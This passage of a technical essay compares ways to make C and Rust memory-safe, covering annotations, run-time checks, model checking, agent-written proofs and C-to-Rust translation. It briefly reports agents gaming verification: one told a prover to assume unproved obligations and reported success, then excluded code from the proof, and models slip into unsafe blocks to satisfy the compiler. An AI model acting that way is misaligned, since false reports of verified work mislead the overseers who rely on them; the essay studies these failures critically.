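4. Rodin, the standard Event-B tool, tries to prove that no event can break an invariant. When a proof fails, the agent repairs the specification and tries again.
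5. Once every proof succeeds, a translator produces C, which nobody reads.

Keller cites the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro as a precedent. Engineers there wrote over 110,000 lines in B, Event-B's predecessor, and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. According to the industry reports he quotes, nobody found a bug after the proofs were complete. He thinks the method stayed rare because writing proofs exhausts people, whereas agents don't get tired.

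He illustrates the method with traffic lights at a crossing. Let n and e be the colours of the north-south and east-west lights. The invariants are

n = green ⇒ e = red, and e = green ⇒ n = red.

Suppose an agent adds an event that simply turns e green. Rodin must then show that n is red whenever the event happens. It can't, because the state "n green, e red" satisfies both invariants beforehand and violates them afterward. The proof goes through only if the agent adds a guard that allows the event when n is red. Rust's compiler would accept the unguarded version, since two green lights are not a memory error. (A Rust programmer could define a single type that lists only the permitted pairs of colours, but the language doesn't require it.)

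The specification Keller prints has one event, which sets both lights to red at the start. It satisfies every invariant even though the lights never change, because no invariant requires that drivers ever be allowed to go.

Keller also claims that tracking ten million pointers is no harder for an agent than tracking ten. He gives no evidence for this, but his design doesn't depend on it, because Rodin checks the agent's work. The design does depend on the translator, and he mentions "certified translators or trusted subsets" without naming one. His method is for new software. The Linux kernel and OpenSSL have no Event-B models, so anyone who wants to keep their C code has to check the code itself.

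### Six ways to check C

Each of the following methods uses annotations, runtime information or a proof to supply some of the facts that C's function signatures leave out.

| Method | Memory errors it excludes | When it acts | Main cost | What someone must write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked C | Out-of-bounds and null accesses in checked code | At compile time where possible, otherwise at run time | Rewriting code to fit the checker | Pointer types and bounds |
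| Apple's `-fbounds-safety` | Out-of-bounds accesses | Same | Adapting each file | Bounds on array parameters and structure fields |
| Fil-C | Out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free | At run time | Programs about 1.5 to 4 times slower | Usually nothing |
| CHERI | Out-of-bounds accesses, and use-after-free with extra software | At run time, in the processor | New processors and wider pointers | Few annotations, some source changes |
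| Bounded model checking | Errors the tool models, up to a fixed number of steps | Before the program runs | Solver time | A harness that sets up the inputs |
| Deductive proof | Errors the logic models, for all permitted inputs | Before the program runs | Very long proofs | Contracts and loop invariants |

The first four do not prevent data races.

### Bounds that the compiler can check

Checked C, a dialect from Microsoft Research, adds pointer types for single objects, arrays and null-terminated strings. A function that adds up the first `n` integers of an array would have this signature:

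```c
int sum(_Array_ptr<int> p : count(n), int n);
```

Because of the annotation, the compiler adds a check to each access `p[i]` inside `sum` unless it can prove that the access is in range. The annotation also requires callers to supply an array with at least `n` elements. The checks can add little running time; developers who ported parts of the FreeBSD kernel reported essentially no slowdown.

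Apple's extension to the Clang compiler is similar. LLVM's *RFC*, the public proposal for it, gives the example `void foo(int *__counted_by(N) ptr, size_t N)`. An access outside the stated range stops the program. Local variables track their bounds without annotations, as LLVM (2025) shows in a tutorial, so programmers mostly annotate function parameters and structure fields. A pointer and its count must also change together, and Clang's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* requires the two assignments to be side by side, with no side effect between them. The growable list from the first section already does this when it stores its new block and doubles `cap`. According to the proposal, as quoted in *enforcing bounds safety in C* (2023), developers had adopted the extension on millions of lines of production C by 2023.

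A narrower attribute, `counted_by`, covers an array at the end of a structure when the array's length varies from one object to the next. The compiler can determine the size of such an array from the call to `malloc`, but only within the function that makes the call. Google's *Bounds Checking Flexible Array Members* (2024) explains that the attribute makes the size available everywhere else.

None of this fixes the caller that holds `first` while the list grows. `first` points to one integer and the program reads one integer, so the access is within bounds. But the block no longer exists, and these annotations don't express that.

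### Letting a model write the annotations

Annotating old code is slow, and some of the code has to change before it can be annotated. In the Lua interpreter, a function called `countint` increments an entry of an array whose size appears nowhere in the function. Someone has to add the size as a parameter, then update the function's callers and their callers to pass it.

Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs*, used GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's, for this job. Their tool, MSA, first runs an older program that infers the easy annotations by conventional analysis, then works up the call graph one function at a time. Each prompt contains the function, the annotated signatures of the functions it calls, and any changes already made to those functions. The model can give a bound, report the bound as unknown, reclassify an array as a string,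 or add a size parameter for the callers to fill in. MSA sends each prompt ten times and takes a majority vote.

On four programs of 445 to 702 lines, GPT-4 got 86% of the annotations right when it received a function with its callees' signatures. It got only 35% right when it received the whole program in one prompt, even though the program fitted. Rust's borrow checker also works from a function and its callees' signatures.

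The researchers also tested MSA on five real code bases, the largest with 147,000 lines, though they examined only a sample of that one. The conventional tool had left 922 pointers without bounds. MSA annotated 797 of them correctly (86%) and 80 incorrectly, and left 45 unannotated. The 86% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because 532 of the correct answers were `count(0)`, the default for a string. For ordinary arrays, where the model had to work out a size, it was right 78% of the time.

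A wrong annotation wastes time but doesn't make memory unsafe, as Aseem Rastogi explained in a talk about *LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* (2025), the later version of the paper. If the model gives `sum` the bound `count(n + 1)`, the compiler flags calls that pass arrays of only `n` elements. If it writes `count(n - 1)`, the program stops when it tries to read the last element. Either way, the program never reads memory outside the array. In one real error of the second kind, the model annotated a Lua function that receives a pointer to the end of some data and reads backward from it. The model declared that the data came after the pointer, so a correct program would halt on a legitimate read.

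The guarantee covers only bounds, and only code that doesn't bypass the checker. To finish porting the FTP server vsftpd, the researchers had to make 176 edits on top of the model's 250. Some of these were "assume" casts, which tell the compiler to accept a bound that it can't verify. The server then started and ran without a failed check. But such a cast would defeat the check if its assumption were false, and an agent told to make the program compile would have an obvious reason to use one.

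### Checking every pointer at run time

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, needs no annotations because each pointer carries the missing facts with it. As Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* explains, a pointer has a visible part, the address, which the program can change as it likes. It also has a hidden part that identifies the object it may access. The program can't read or overwrite the hidden part. An access of s bytes at address a goes ahead only if

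lower ≤ a and a + s ≤ upper,

where lower and upper are the object's limits. When the program frees an object, Fil-C sets upper equal to lower, so every later access fails. A garbage collector reuses the memory only after the last pointer to it has gone, so a stale pointer can never end up pointing to a new object.

In the list example, Fil-C stops the program with an error message if it reads `first` after `realloc` has released the old block. Because Fil-C checks the address against the pointer's own object, it also catches the access to `items[400]` that AddressSanitizer can miss. It still allows the program to read an unused slot inside the block.

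Speed was the main obstacle for Fil-C. One early design ran 200 times slower than ordinary C, a later one about 10 times slower, and the current one about 4 times slower in bad cases. By August 2026 the overhead in good cases was about 1.5 times, according to mohakchugh.is-a.dev, a programmer's blog. The blog lists CPython, OpenSSH and GNU Emacs among the programs that run with Fil-C. In *Fil-C*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Alden (2025) reports compiling the Bash shell with Fil-C and noticing no slowdown in daily use. He admits that this is nearly the best case, since a shell spends most of its time running other programs.

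Fil-C also doubles the memory taken up by structures that contain pointers. Every library in the program must be compiled with Fil-C too, and the result can't link with Rust. The kernel still needs an ordinary compiler. When Alden wrote, the project had one active contributor. Data races can still produce wrong results, although they can't corrupt the hidden bounds.

CHERI puts a similar check in the processor, which enforces bounds stored in each 128-bit pointer. Few people have such a processor, and C code that assumes 64-bit pointers needs changes. According to Fil-C's design document, Fil-C also handles use-after-free more deterministically than CHERI does.

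All these run-time checks turn memory corruption into a crash, which can still be serious. Apple's kernel documentation, in a copy at iossec.tech, warns developers not to enable bounds checks lightly, because they can add new reasons for the kernel to panic. An attacker who finds such a bug can't take over the machine but may be able to crash it repeatedly. Rust has the same problem, since its programs also panic on a bad array index. Alden argues that a slower program is often preferable to an exploitable one. According to Fil-C's website, its C has no `unsafe` statement that would let a programmer switch the checks off.

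Rust and Fil-C differ in when they report use-after-free errors. Rust's compiler reports the faulty list caller while the agent is still working on the code, but Fil-C reports it only when the program runs with a full list, which may be months after release.

### A comparison with Rust and Go

In *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026) tested whether layers of protection could make C as safe as Rust, and how much those layers would slow it down. They took C, Rust and Go programs for nine tasks from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public speed contest. They built the C programs with combinations of Checked C, hardening flags, AddressSanitizer, its hardware-assisted version, HWASAN, and two special memory allocators. They ran each combination 30 times on an Apple M1 laptop under Linux.

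The allocators make stale pointers less dangerous. FFMalloc never gives out the same address twice, and MarkUs holds back a freed block until a scan finds no pointers to it. With either one, the faulty list caller would still read the old block, but that block could not contain a new object.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many of six classes of memory error did Checked C plus an allocator cover? | Five, all but uninitialized variables |
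| How many known vulnerabilities fall in those five classes? | 12,287, or 99.8% of those in all six |
| How did the speed compare? | Rust had the lowest median time on seven of nine tasks, and protected C took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long as Rust |
| Did the C programs accept Checked C annotations? | 14 of 33 (42%) failed to compile |
| Did the tools work together? | The allocators did. HWASAN with Checked C crashed at the first memory allocation. |

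The coverage figures come largely from claims by the tools' developers. Laramore and colleagues tested the combinations on five small example programs and four known exploits. Their six classes also leave out data races, which safe Rust prevents but these combinations don't, so the 99.8% figure is generous.

The speed results are uneven. When the researchers compared the fastest runs instead of the medians, Rust led on only four tasks. They report slowdowns of more than 70% for programs that allocate a lot of memory, such as one that counts DNA sequences, but elsewhere in the study, FFMalloc alone made that program 3.7% faster. All 14 programs that failed to compile used OpenMP, a system for multi-threading, and the Checked C compiler is an unfinished fork of an old version of Clang. The study is good evidence against combining research prototypes, but it has less bearing on Fil-C and Apple's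 extension, which it didn't test.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker looks for a failing run without executing the program. It copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and turns the result into one large formula. For runs of up to k steps, the formula is

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

The formula is true if the program starts in a permitted state, takes k legal steps, and is in a bad state at some point. A solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a concrete failure, and if none exist, no run of that length can fail. For the list with room for four items, the user can let `len` be anything from 1 to 4, and the solver will return 4 without anyone having to think of testing a full list. Longer runs may still fail, unless the tool can also show that no loop continues past the bound.

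Checking part of a large program requires a harness, a short piece of code that sets up the inputs and stands in for the rest of the program. A harness that wrongly assumed `len` is always less than `cap` would hide the bug in the faulty caller. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) had a coding agent write harnesses for curl, the data-transfer tool, and libuv, an input/output library. Independent guards checked the harnesses for soundness, to avoid hiding real errors, and for precision, to avoid raising false ones. Existing verifiers then exposed assertion violations from the projects' past. The study was exploratory, and rediscovering old errors is easier to arrange than finding new ones.

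### Deductive proof

Deductive proof has no bound on the number of steps. The programmer gives each function a contract, and the prover shows that the body fulfils it for every permitted input. In Frama-C, a widely used system for C, the contract for `sum` could begin like this:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0 && \valid_read(p + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing; */
int sum(const int *p, int n);
```

The first line requires the caller to supply `n` readable integers. The second requires that `sum` change nothing the caller can see. The loop also needs an invariant, and the contract must limit the integers' values because overflowing the sum is undefined behaviour. As *AutoICE* (2025) describes, Frama-C turns the code and contract into logical goals and passes them to automatic provers. The code counts as verified only when the provers have proved every goal.

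Models have been inconsistent at writing these contracts. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) compared five methods and found simple rules more reliable than models, particularly for safety properties. But in *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026), adding facts from static analysis to the prompts raised the share of programs with complete proofs by between 24.7% and 51.7%, depending on the model.

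Agents have since verified much larger pieces of C. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports completed proofs for 27 functions in the compression library behind the xz tools. Agents wrote the proofs in separation logic, people approved the contracts, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked every step. The largest function has 338 lines of C. Its proof has 183,268 lines and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The proof is long partly because macros expand the function to 1,934 lines and the agents copied the same arguments many times.

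The agents were not allowed to change a contract or an invariant. One reached a goal it couldn't prove, because the stated invariant permitted a combination of states that the C code never enters. It stopped, explained why the combination was impossible and proposed a stronger invariant. A person approved the change, and agents then proved the new condition at each of the nine places that had to establish it.

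The proofs assume that `malloc` and `free` are correct, and they apply to a modified copy of the source because the logic can't handle some of the original's control flow. The work also uncovered undefined behaviour in the decoder, which adds zero to a null pointer when its input is empty. The contract of the 338-line function excludes empty input, so the function's proof is complete even though the original code has the defect.

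Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, went further with xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on several processor cores at once. Agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and the work uncovered 11 bugs. The proof covers the compiled binary, so it doesn't depend on the C compiler being correct. It rules out buffer overflows, use-after-free and concurrency bugs throughout the kernel, which wasn't designed to be verified.

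The two researchers designed the framework and the main abstractions themselves, and their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper. The result is a whole C program with a stronger guarantee than Rust's compiler gives, including for code that Rust would put in unsafe blocks. The effort involved makes it hard to imagine doing the same for the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines and changes every day.

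Proof may take less work when an agent uses a prover's feedback while writing the code. *KernelArmor* (2026) checks programs in CUDA, a C++-based language for graphics processors. On about 1,400 existing programs, it could establish memory and thread safety for only 11.4%, and it flagged possible safety bugs in 78.6%. Agents that used its feedback while optimizing code ended with verified programs in all 77 runs and kept 99% of the speed gain they achieved without verification.

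### What the specification leaves out

The main theorem about xv6 has the same gap as Keller's traffic lights, because a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Under the theorem, after a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of the listed errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge the gap and point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one process can't read another's secrets.

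The closest test of Keller's workflow used a different language. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software and its specifications in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. The prover discharged all 49,280 obligations, but some of the code was wrong. In the SSH component, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. The initial handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH. The proofs could not catch the error because no specification covered the order of the fields. In an encryption routine, the agent had used two bits per coefficient throughout, which is right only for the smallest version of the algorithm.

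Keller addresses such errors with the paraphrase in his third step. It could expose an incorrect statement in a specification, but a person reading the SSH paraphrase would have had to notice that something was missing. Philipp relies on more kinds of checks, such as published test values and trials against independent software, and these found both errors. He estimates that the agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but he bases this on only one comparison, of six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer.

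Defenders of proof have a better answer when only memory safety matters, because "never access invalid memory" means the same thing in every program and nobody has to invent that part of the specification. Neither of Philipp's errors was a memory error, and Rust's compiler would have accepted both. Someone still has to check the assumptions, such as the contract that excludes an empty input.

Agents can abuse assumptions too. In one of Philipp's early runs, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. He couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the proof. Shlyakhtun and colleagues had a firmer safeguard. Rocq has a command that lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, and they ran it on every function they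 reported.

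## The case that passing the compiler is not enough

In Rust, the keyword `unsafe` marks code that relies on assumptions the compiler has not proved. The borrow checker's guarantee depends on those assumptions, and even when they all hold, it covers only memory safety. An agent that revises its code until it compiles can therefore leave the bug in place, either by moving the rejected pointer into an `unsafe` block or by rearranging the data so that the same mistake no longer involves a pointer.

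### What an unsafe block permits

Unsafe Rust adds only five abilities, according to the Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do*. Code can follow a raw pointer, which is an address with no lifetime, as in C. It can also call functions marked unsafe, including C functions, use global variables that can change, and read the fields of a union, which share the same bytes. Finally, a programmer can implement an unsafe trait such as `Send` by hand, and the compiler then accepts without checking that the type can move between threads. The borrow checker still examines ordinary references inside an unsafe block, but misusing any of the five abilities can cause undefined behaviour, as in C.

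A reviewer can't judge an unsafe block by reading only the block. The Rust Project's *Working with Unsafe* describes a function that checks whether an index is less than an array's length, then reads the item in an unsafe block without checking again. If someone changes `<` to `<=` in the safe code, the function can read one item past the end, even though the unsafe block hasn't changed.

There the two lines are next to each other. They can be much further apart when the unsafe block relies on stored data, as in this simplified vector, which adapts an example from Jung (2016), in *The Scope of Unsafe*:

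```rust
mod list {
    // Rule: len never exceeds the number of slots in items.
    pub struct List { items: Box<[i32]>, len: usize }

    impl List {
        pub fn last(&self) -> Option<i32> {
            if self.len == 0 { return None; }
            // SAFETY: slot len - 1 is inside the block.
            Some(unsafe { *self.items.get_unchecked(self.len - 1) })
        }

        // Added later, hundreds of lines further down:
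        pub fn make_room(&mut self) { self.len += 2; }
    }
}
```

`make_room` should enlarge the block, but it raises the item count instead. Suppose the block has four slots of 4 bytes each. If the list holds four items, `make_room` sets `len` to 6, and `last` then reads slot 5, at bytes 20 to 23, which is past the end of the 16-byte block. If the list holds two items, `last` reads slot 3, which exists but is unused, so the answer is wrong but the access is valid. As with the C list, a test on a short list won't reveal the memory error.

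The invalid read happens in `last`, but Jung argues that `make_room` is at fault, since the fix is to remove or correct it and nobody would think of changing `last`. The compiler can't detect the error because it has no information about the rule connecting the block and the integer. In a type with the same two fields but no unsafe code, adding 2 to `len` would not affect memory safety. Jung notes that even academic researchers had wrongly assumed that checking the functions containing unsafe code was enough.

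### How privacy limits the reading

Neither field of `List` is marked `pub`, so both are private, and the compiler rejects `l.len += 2` anywhere outside `list`. Only code inside `list`, including any nested modules, can break the rule. To check that the code is sound, meaning that no safe use of it can cause undefined behaviour, a reviewer therefore has to read the whole module, including its safe functions, but nothing outside it. If `len` were marked `pub`, the reviewer would have to search the entire program, as in C.

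The compiler does not give this protection against an agent working inside the module. The agent can add `make_room` to a file of otherwise correct code, and the build succeeds. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Fields* proposes letting the programmer declare the field as `unsafe len: usize`. Any use of the field that might break its rule would then need an unsafe block, so `make_room` would no longer compile as written. Stabilizing the feature is one of the Rust Project's goals for 2026.

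### Failures in the kernel and in bindings to C

The first numbered vulnerability in the Linux kernel's Rust code was of this kind. It was in Binder, a driver that handles communication between parts of Android. An unsafe block removed an item from a linked list, and the comment above it explained that the item could only be in that list or in no list. As Linux's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes, another function, `Node::release`, made the comment false:

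1. It took the lock that protected the list.
2. It moved all the items to a temporary list.
3. It released the lock.
4. It went through the temporary list.

During the last step, an item was in a list that the comment didn't cover. If another thread removed the item at that moment, both threads changed the same neighbouring pointers, and the kernel crashed. The developers fixed the bug by changing `Node::release`, not the unsafe block.

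A binding, a Rust library that wraps a C library, depends even more on what people write down. Whoever writes it must express the facts in the C manual as Rust signatures, and the compiler can't check those signatures against the manual. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) shows a use-after-free in a program that forbids unsafe code. The program asks an SSH connection twice which login methods the server accepts, then prints the first answer, which points into a buffer that the C library freed on the second call. The binding asks only for a shared borrow of the connection, so the compiler lets the program keep the first answer while it requests the second. If the binding had asked for an exclusive borrow, the compiler would have rejected the program, just as it rejected the faulty list caller.

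Momeu and Sen's agents found 213 bugs that cause undefined behaviour in 19 widely used Rust packages, including bindings to OpenSSL and SQLite, and another 11 in the Rust layer of the Linux kernel. These packages mostly exist to call C and C++, so the count is weak evidence of how common such bugs are in ordinary Rust code. But ordinary Rust programs use these packages, and one wrong signature in a binding is enough to break Rust's memory-safety guarantee for every program that uses it.

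Models also write new unsafe code. According to *AdaTrans*, they frequently resort to unsafe blocks or raw pointers when the borrow checker rejects an attempt, partly because both are common in the systems code they were trained on. *Heimdall* (2026) found the same problem in models' translations of eBPF programs from C to Rust. These programs run inside the Linux kernel after its verifier has checked them. The Rust library Aya provides typed wrappers for the kernel functions they call, but some translations bypassed the wrappers, for instance by converting the number 5, which identifies one of these functions, directly into a function pointer. Two other translations reproduced an over-read in the C originals and discarded the result that would have reported a failed read. The compiler and the verifier accepted such code.

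### Stale indices

An agent can also keep the logic of a use-after-free without writing any unsafe code. Graphs and doubly linked lists fit Rust's borrowing rules badly, so programmers often put all the records in one array and refer to each by its position. To the borrow checker, a position is just a number. In this example, an appointment refers to a patient:

```rust
let mut patients = vec![Some("Ana"), Some("Ben")];
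let appointment = 1;                       // Ben is in slot 1
patients[1] = None;                        // Ben leaves
patients[1] = Some("Carla");               // Carla gets the free slot
println!("{:?}", patients[appointment]);   // prints Some("Carla")
```

If `appointment` were a reference to Ben's record, the compiler would reject the change to the array while the reference was still in use. With an index, the program compiles, runs without an error and shows the wrong patient. AddressSanitizer wouldn't report the same mistake in C either, since slot 1 is live memory.

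Memory is safer than it would be with a stale C pointer. Rust checks that the index is in range, and the program gets either a complete record of the right type or an empty slot. The mistake can't overwrite unrelated data, and it doesn't allow the compiler to delete other checks. But the appointment still refers to the wrong person. If the records were bank accounts or login sessions, that would itself be a security hole. The bug may also be harder to notice than the C version, which sometimes crashes.

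Some tools for translating C rely on array indices. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) presents one that rewrites the C before a model translates it. For each pointer in a function that uses pointer arithmetic, the tool declares an integer that tracks the pointer's position in its array. This is harmless as long as nothing reuses or reorders the array positions while the integer is in use, but the borrow checker doesn't enforce that condition.

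The usual remedy is the generational index, which Docs.rs' *Crate generational_arena* explains. The collection keeps a counter that goes up whenever it deletes a record. Each record stores a generation, which is the counter's value when the record was inserted. An index consists of a slot and a generation.

| Event | Counter | Slot 1 | Lookup with Ben's index (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben arrives | 0 | Ben, generation 0 | Ben |
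| Ben leaves | 1 | empty | nothing |
| Carla arrives | 1 | Carla, generation 1 | nothing, because 0 ≠ 1 |

The lookup returns an `Option`, so the caller has to handle the case where the record is gone. This takes a little extra memory and one comparison per access. A 64-bit counter incremented a billion times a second would take more than 500 years to repeat a value.

Generational indices turn a silent error into one the program can detect, but only at run time. The compiler also accepts plain indices, so the programmer or model has to choose the safer kind. A C programmer could use generational indices too.

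### Errors that safe Rust allows

The Rust Project publishes a list of things that the language considers "safe", which ends with deleting the production database. The main kinds of error that remain are these:

| Error | How it can happen in safe Rust |
|---|---|
| Memory leak | Two `Rc` values point to each other, so the program never frees either. |
| Deadlock | One thread holds lock A and waits for B, while another holds B and waits for A. |
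| Panic | The program uses an index past the end of an array, or calls `unwrap` on a value that is missing. |
| Wrapped integer | In a release build, adding 10 to an 8-bit value of 250 gives 4. |
| Race condition without a data race | Two threads each lock an account, see a balance of 100 and unlock it. Each then locks it again and withdraws 80, which leaves −60. |
| Wrong logic | The program sorts in the wrong order, or charges the wrong customer. |

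Integer overflow is easy to miss because the result depends on the build. Debug builds, which programmers normally use for testing, panic on overflow. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* calls overflow a programmer's error but allows other builds to wrap the value, as release builds do by default. Wrapping is still better than signed overflow in C, which is undefined behavior. If a wrapped number is later used as an array index, safe Rust checks it against the bounds, but unsafe code may use it without a check.

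A recent audit shows how serious the remaining errors can be. The uutils project has rewritten the GNU coreutils, basic Unix commands such as `cp`, `rm` and `sort`, in Rust, and Ubuntu made the new versions its default in release 25.10. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, then paid a security firm to examine them. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues over two rounds, most of which have since been fixed. Of the 73 issues in the first round, seven were critical and eleven were high-impact, according to a summary quoted in Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026).

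*Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, by the Rust consultancy corrode, points out that the borrow checker caught none of the 44 bugs that received vulnerability numbers. The largest group was races involving files. The `install` command, for example, deleted the old file at a path and then created a new one there. Between the two steps, an attacker with access to the directory could put a link to the system's password file at that path, and `install`, running with full privileges, would overwrite the password file. The corrected version refuses to continue if anything already exists at the path. No Rust rule applies because the conflict is between two programs that share data on a disk.

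The worst bug came from doing two steps in the wrong order. The `chroot` command confines a program to one directory, which an attacker may control. The Rust version entered that directory before looking up a user name, and the lookup can load libraries from the directory and run their code with full privileges. Another bug came from misreading the original command. In GNU's version, `kill -1` means signal 1, and the user must specify which process receives it. The Rust version instead sent the default signal to every process it could reach.

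According to corrode, experienced people wrote this code, so the audit is evidence about Rust rather than about AI models. It also found that Rust made matters worse in one respect. Rust's most convenient file functions take a path and look it up again each time, while C programmers more naturally keep a file open and use its handle, which avoids many of these races.

### Gopinathan on translating C

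Most systems code is not new, so many researchers want models to translate existing C into Rust. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-languages researcher, argues in *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* that nobody has properly defined this task. He does not object to Rust for new code, and his essay starts from the Google results that Vander Stoep (2025) presents in *Rust in Android*.

His first example is C2Rust, a tool that translates C by fixed rules. Given a C function that swaps two integers through pointers, it produces an unsafe function that takes two raw pointers. C doesn't state the pointers' lifetimes or whether they may be equal, so the tool can't use references. A Rust programmer would write `fn swap(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32)`. In C, `swap(&x, &x)` is legal and changes nothing, but the equivalent call to this Rust function doesn't compile. A translator must therefore check that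 no caller passes the same address twice before choosing the safe signature.

Rust can check each function against its signature, but somebody first has to work out the signature, and that depends on the whole program. Models are supposed to be bad at this kind of whole-program reasoning. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that translating one unit at a time often fails on pointers. In its example, a function inserts an item into a tree. The function never allocates or frees the tree, so it should borrow the tree, and the borrow has to be exclusive because the function increases the tree's length. If an earlier step gave the tree the wrong kind of pointer, the conflict appears only later, where the code uses that pointer.

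Gopinathan also argues that good C and good Rust have different structures. To add up a linked list, a C programmer writes a loop that follows `next` pointers. C2Rust keeps the loop and the pointers, so its output is as unsafe as the original. In Rust, the natural version is `ls.iter().sum()`, and the code that implements the list type handles the pointers. Gopinathan thinks Rust reduces memory bugs because programmers can build such abstractions. He concludes that a translator has to recognize what the C code is for and choose the corresponding abstraction.

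It then becomes hard to say when a translation is correct. For example, `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` in C and `for i in 0..10` in Rust are not always equivalent. In C, the loop body can pass the address of `i` to a function that changes `i` and skips some iterations. In Rust, an iterator supplies the next value regardless of what the body does. The translation is therefore correct only if the C loop body leaves `i` unchanged. According to Gopinathan, C code specifies more than its programmer had in mind. Preserving everything it specifies leads to unsafe Rust, so a translator who wants safe Rust has to decide what to drop. Rust also lacks a complete formal semantics, so there is no agreed basis for proving the two versions equivalent.

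He overstates the problem when he leaves "vibes" as the only way to judge a translation. For a complete program, a reasonable standard is

R(x) = C(x) for every x in D,

where C(x) and R(x) are what the C and Rust programs output for input x, and D is the set of inputs for which the C program has defined behaviour. Tests can check this for some inputs, even though they can't prove it for all of them. The standard is harder to apply to a library, whose future callers nobody knows, or to a program whose users rely on its bugs.

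*RustAssure* (2025) applies a similar standard to single functions. It runs the C original and a model's translation on symbols that stand for unknown inputs, then compares the results. When translating a function from the library libcsv that reads options such as `option=value`, the model omitted a step that moves a pointer forward, so the Rust version returned `option=` where the C version returned `option`. The borrow checker can't catch this error because the extra equals sign breaks no ownership rule. Gopinathan himself accepts that researchers can reason rigorously about smaller parts of the problem. *Heimdall* attempts one such part by formally verifying translations of eBPF programs.

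### Audits and crashes

Rust's defenders reply that unsafe code is at least easy to find. A text search lists every unsafe block in a project, and Rust's privacy rules determine which modules a reviewer must read. A project can also include the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block that an agent adds. In C, almost any use of a pointer could cause a memory error.

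Models have made the audits cheap. Momeu and Sen's median cost was less than $50 per audit. In their controlled study of git2, a binding to the version-control library libgit2, a judge model graded 838 findings and rated only one false. They also asked an agent to remove unnecessary unsafe code from git2. It produced 28 patches for $13.48, removing 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword in total. The package's tests still passed with each patch.

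A single audit doesn't find everything, however. Of the 51 previously unreported defects in the study, 15 appeared in only one of its 24 audits. Forbidding unsafe code also applies only to a project's own source. The SSH program forbade unsafe code and still read freed memory, because the mistake was in a library.

The defenders also reply that a crash usually does less harm than corrupted memory, which applies equally to run-time checks in C. *Language guarantees*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, contrasts following a null pointer, which is undefined behaviour, with unwrapping a missing value, which reliably causes a panic.

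The coreutils audit supports this reply too. It found no buffer overflows, use-after-free bugs or data races in the Rust versions, whereas the GNU versions have had several memory errors in recent years, including heap overflows in `split` and `unexpand`. corrode concedes that people have had 40 years to find such bugs in the GNU tools, and that the Rust versions may contain some that the auditors missed.

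The Binder bug is weaker support than it first appears. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* notes that the bug was announced alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code, but the kernel contains far more C than Rust. The article also says the bug can't let an attacker take control, while the official record describes corrupted pointers and doesn't rule that out.

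Crashes can also cause large outages. In November 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, grew past a size limit. A Rust program called `unwrap` on the resulting error and panicked, and much of the company's network stopped delivering pages. Other errors cause no crash. The Rust version of `chmod -R`, which changes permissions on many files, could fail on half of them and still report success if the last one worked.

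## How well do models understand whole C programs?

Tratt's case for ownership checks depends on his observation that models often fail to account for the program around a function. Researchers can test this by asking models to judge existing C code for which a formal tool or running the code has established the right answer.

Early results supported Tratt. *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) asked eleven models, all now obsolete, whether changing one element of a C program would affect a particular function. GPT-4-turbo was right 82% of the time when the two had no connection, 53% when data passed directly from one to the other, and 32% when the data took two steps. Its accuracy rose to 52% at three steps, but only 62 questions had that many. Some models seem to have assumed that everything was connected. GPT-3.5-turbo recognized 73% of the one-step links but only 8% of the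 unconnected pairs. The models had to answer within 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left little room to work through the code.

### Verdicts on 500 programs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models on 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025, an annual contest for program-verification tools. Each task pairs a single-file C program with one of five properties: memory safety, no signed-integer overflow, termination, no call to a designated error function, and no data races. Each property has 100 tasks and holds in half of them. The programs range from 8 to 398 lines, with a median of 56. The researchers removed the comments, which might have given the answer away. Each model read the program and judged whether the property held, without tools and with any optional reasoning mode off, though the prompt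 told it to go through the code step by step.

These are the percentages of correct verdicts for seven of the 14 models. "Safe" means that the property in question holds.

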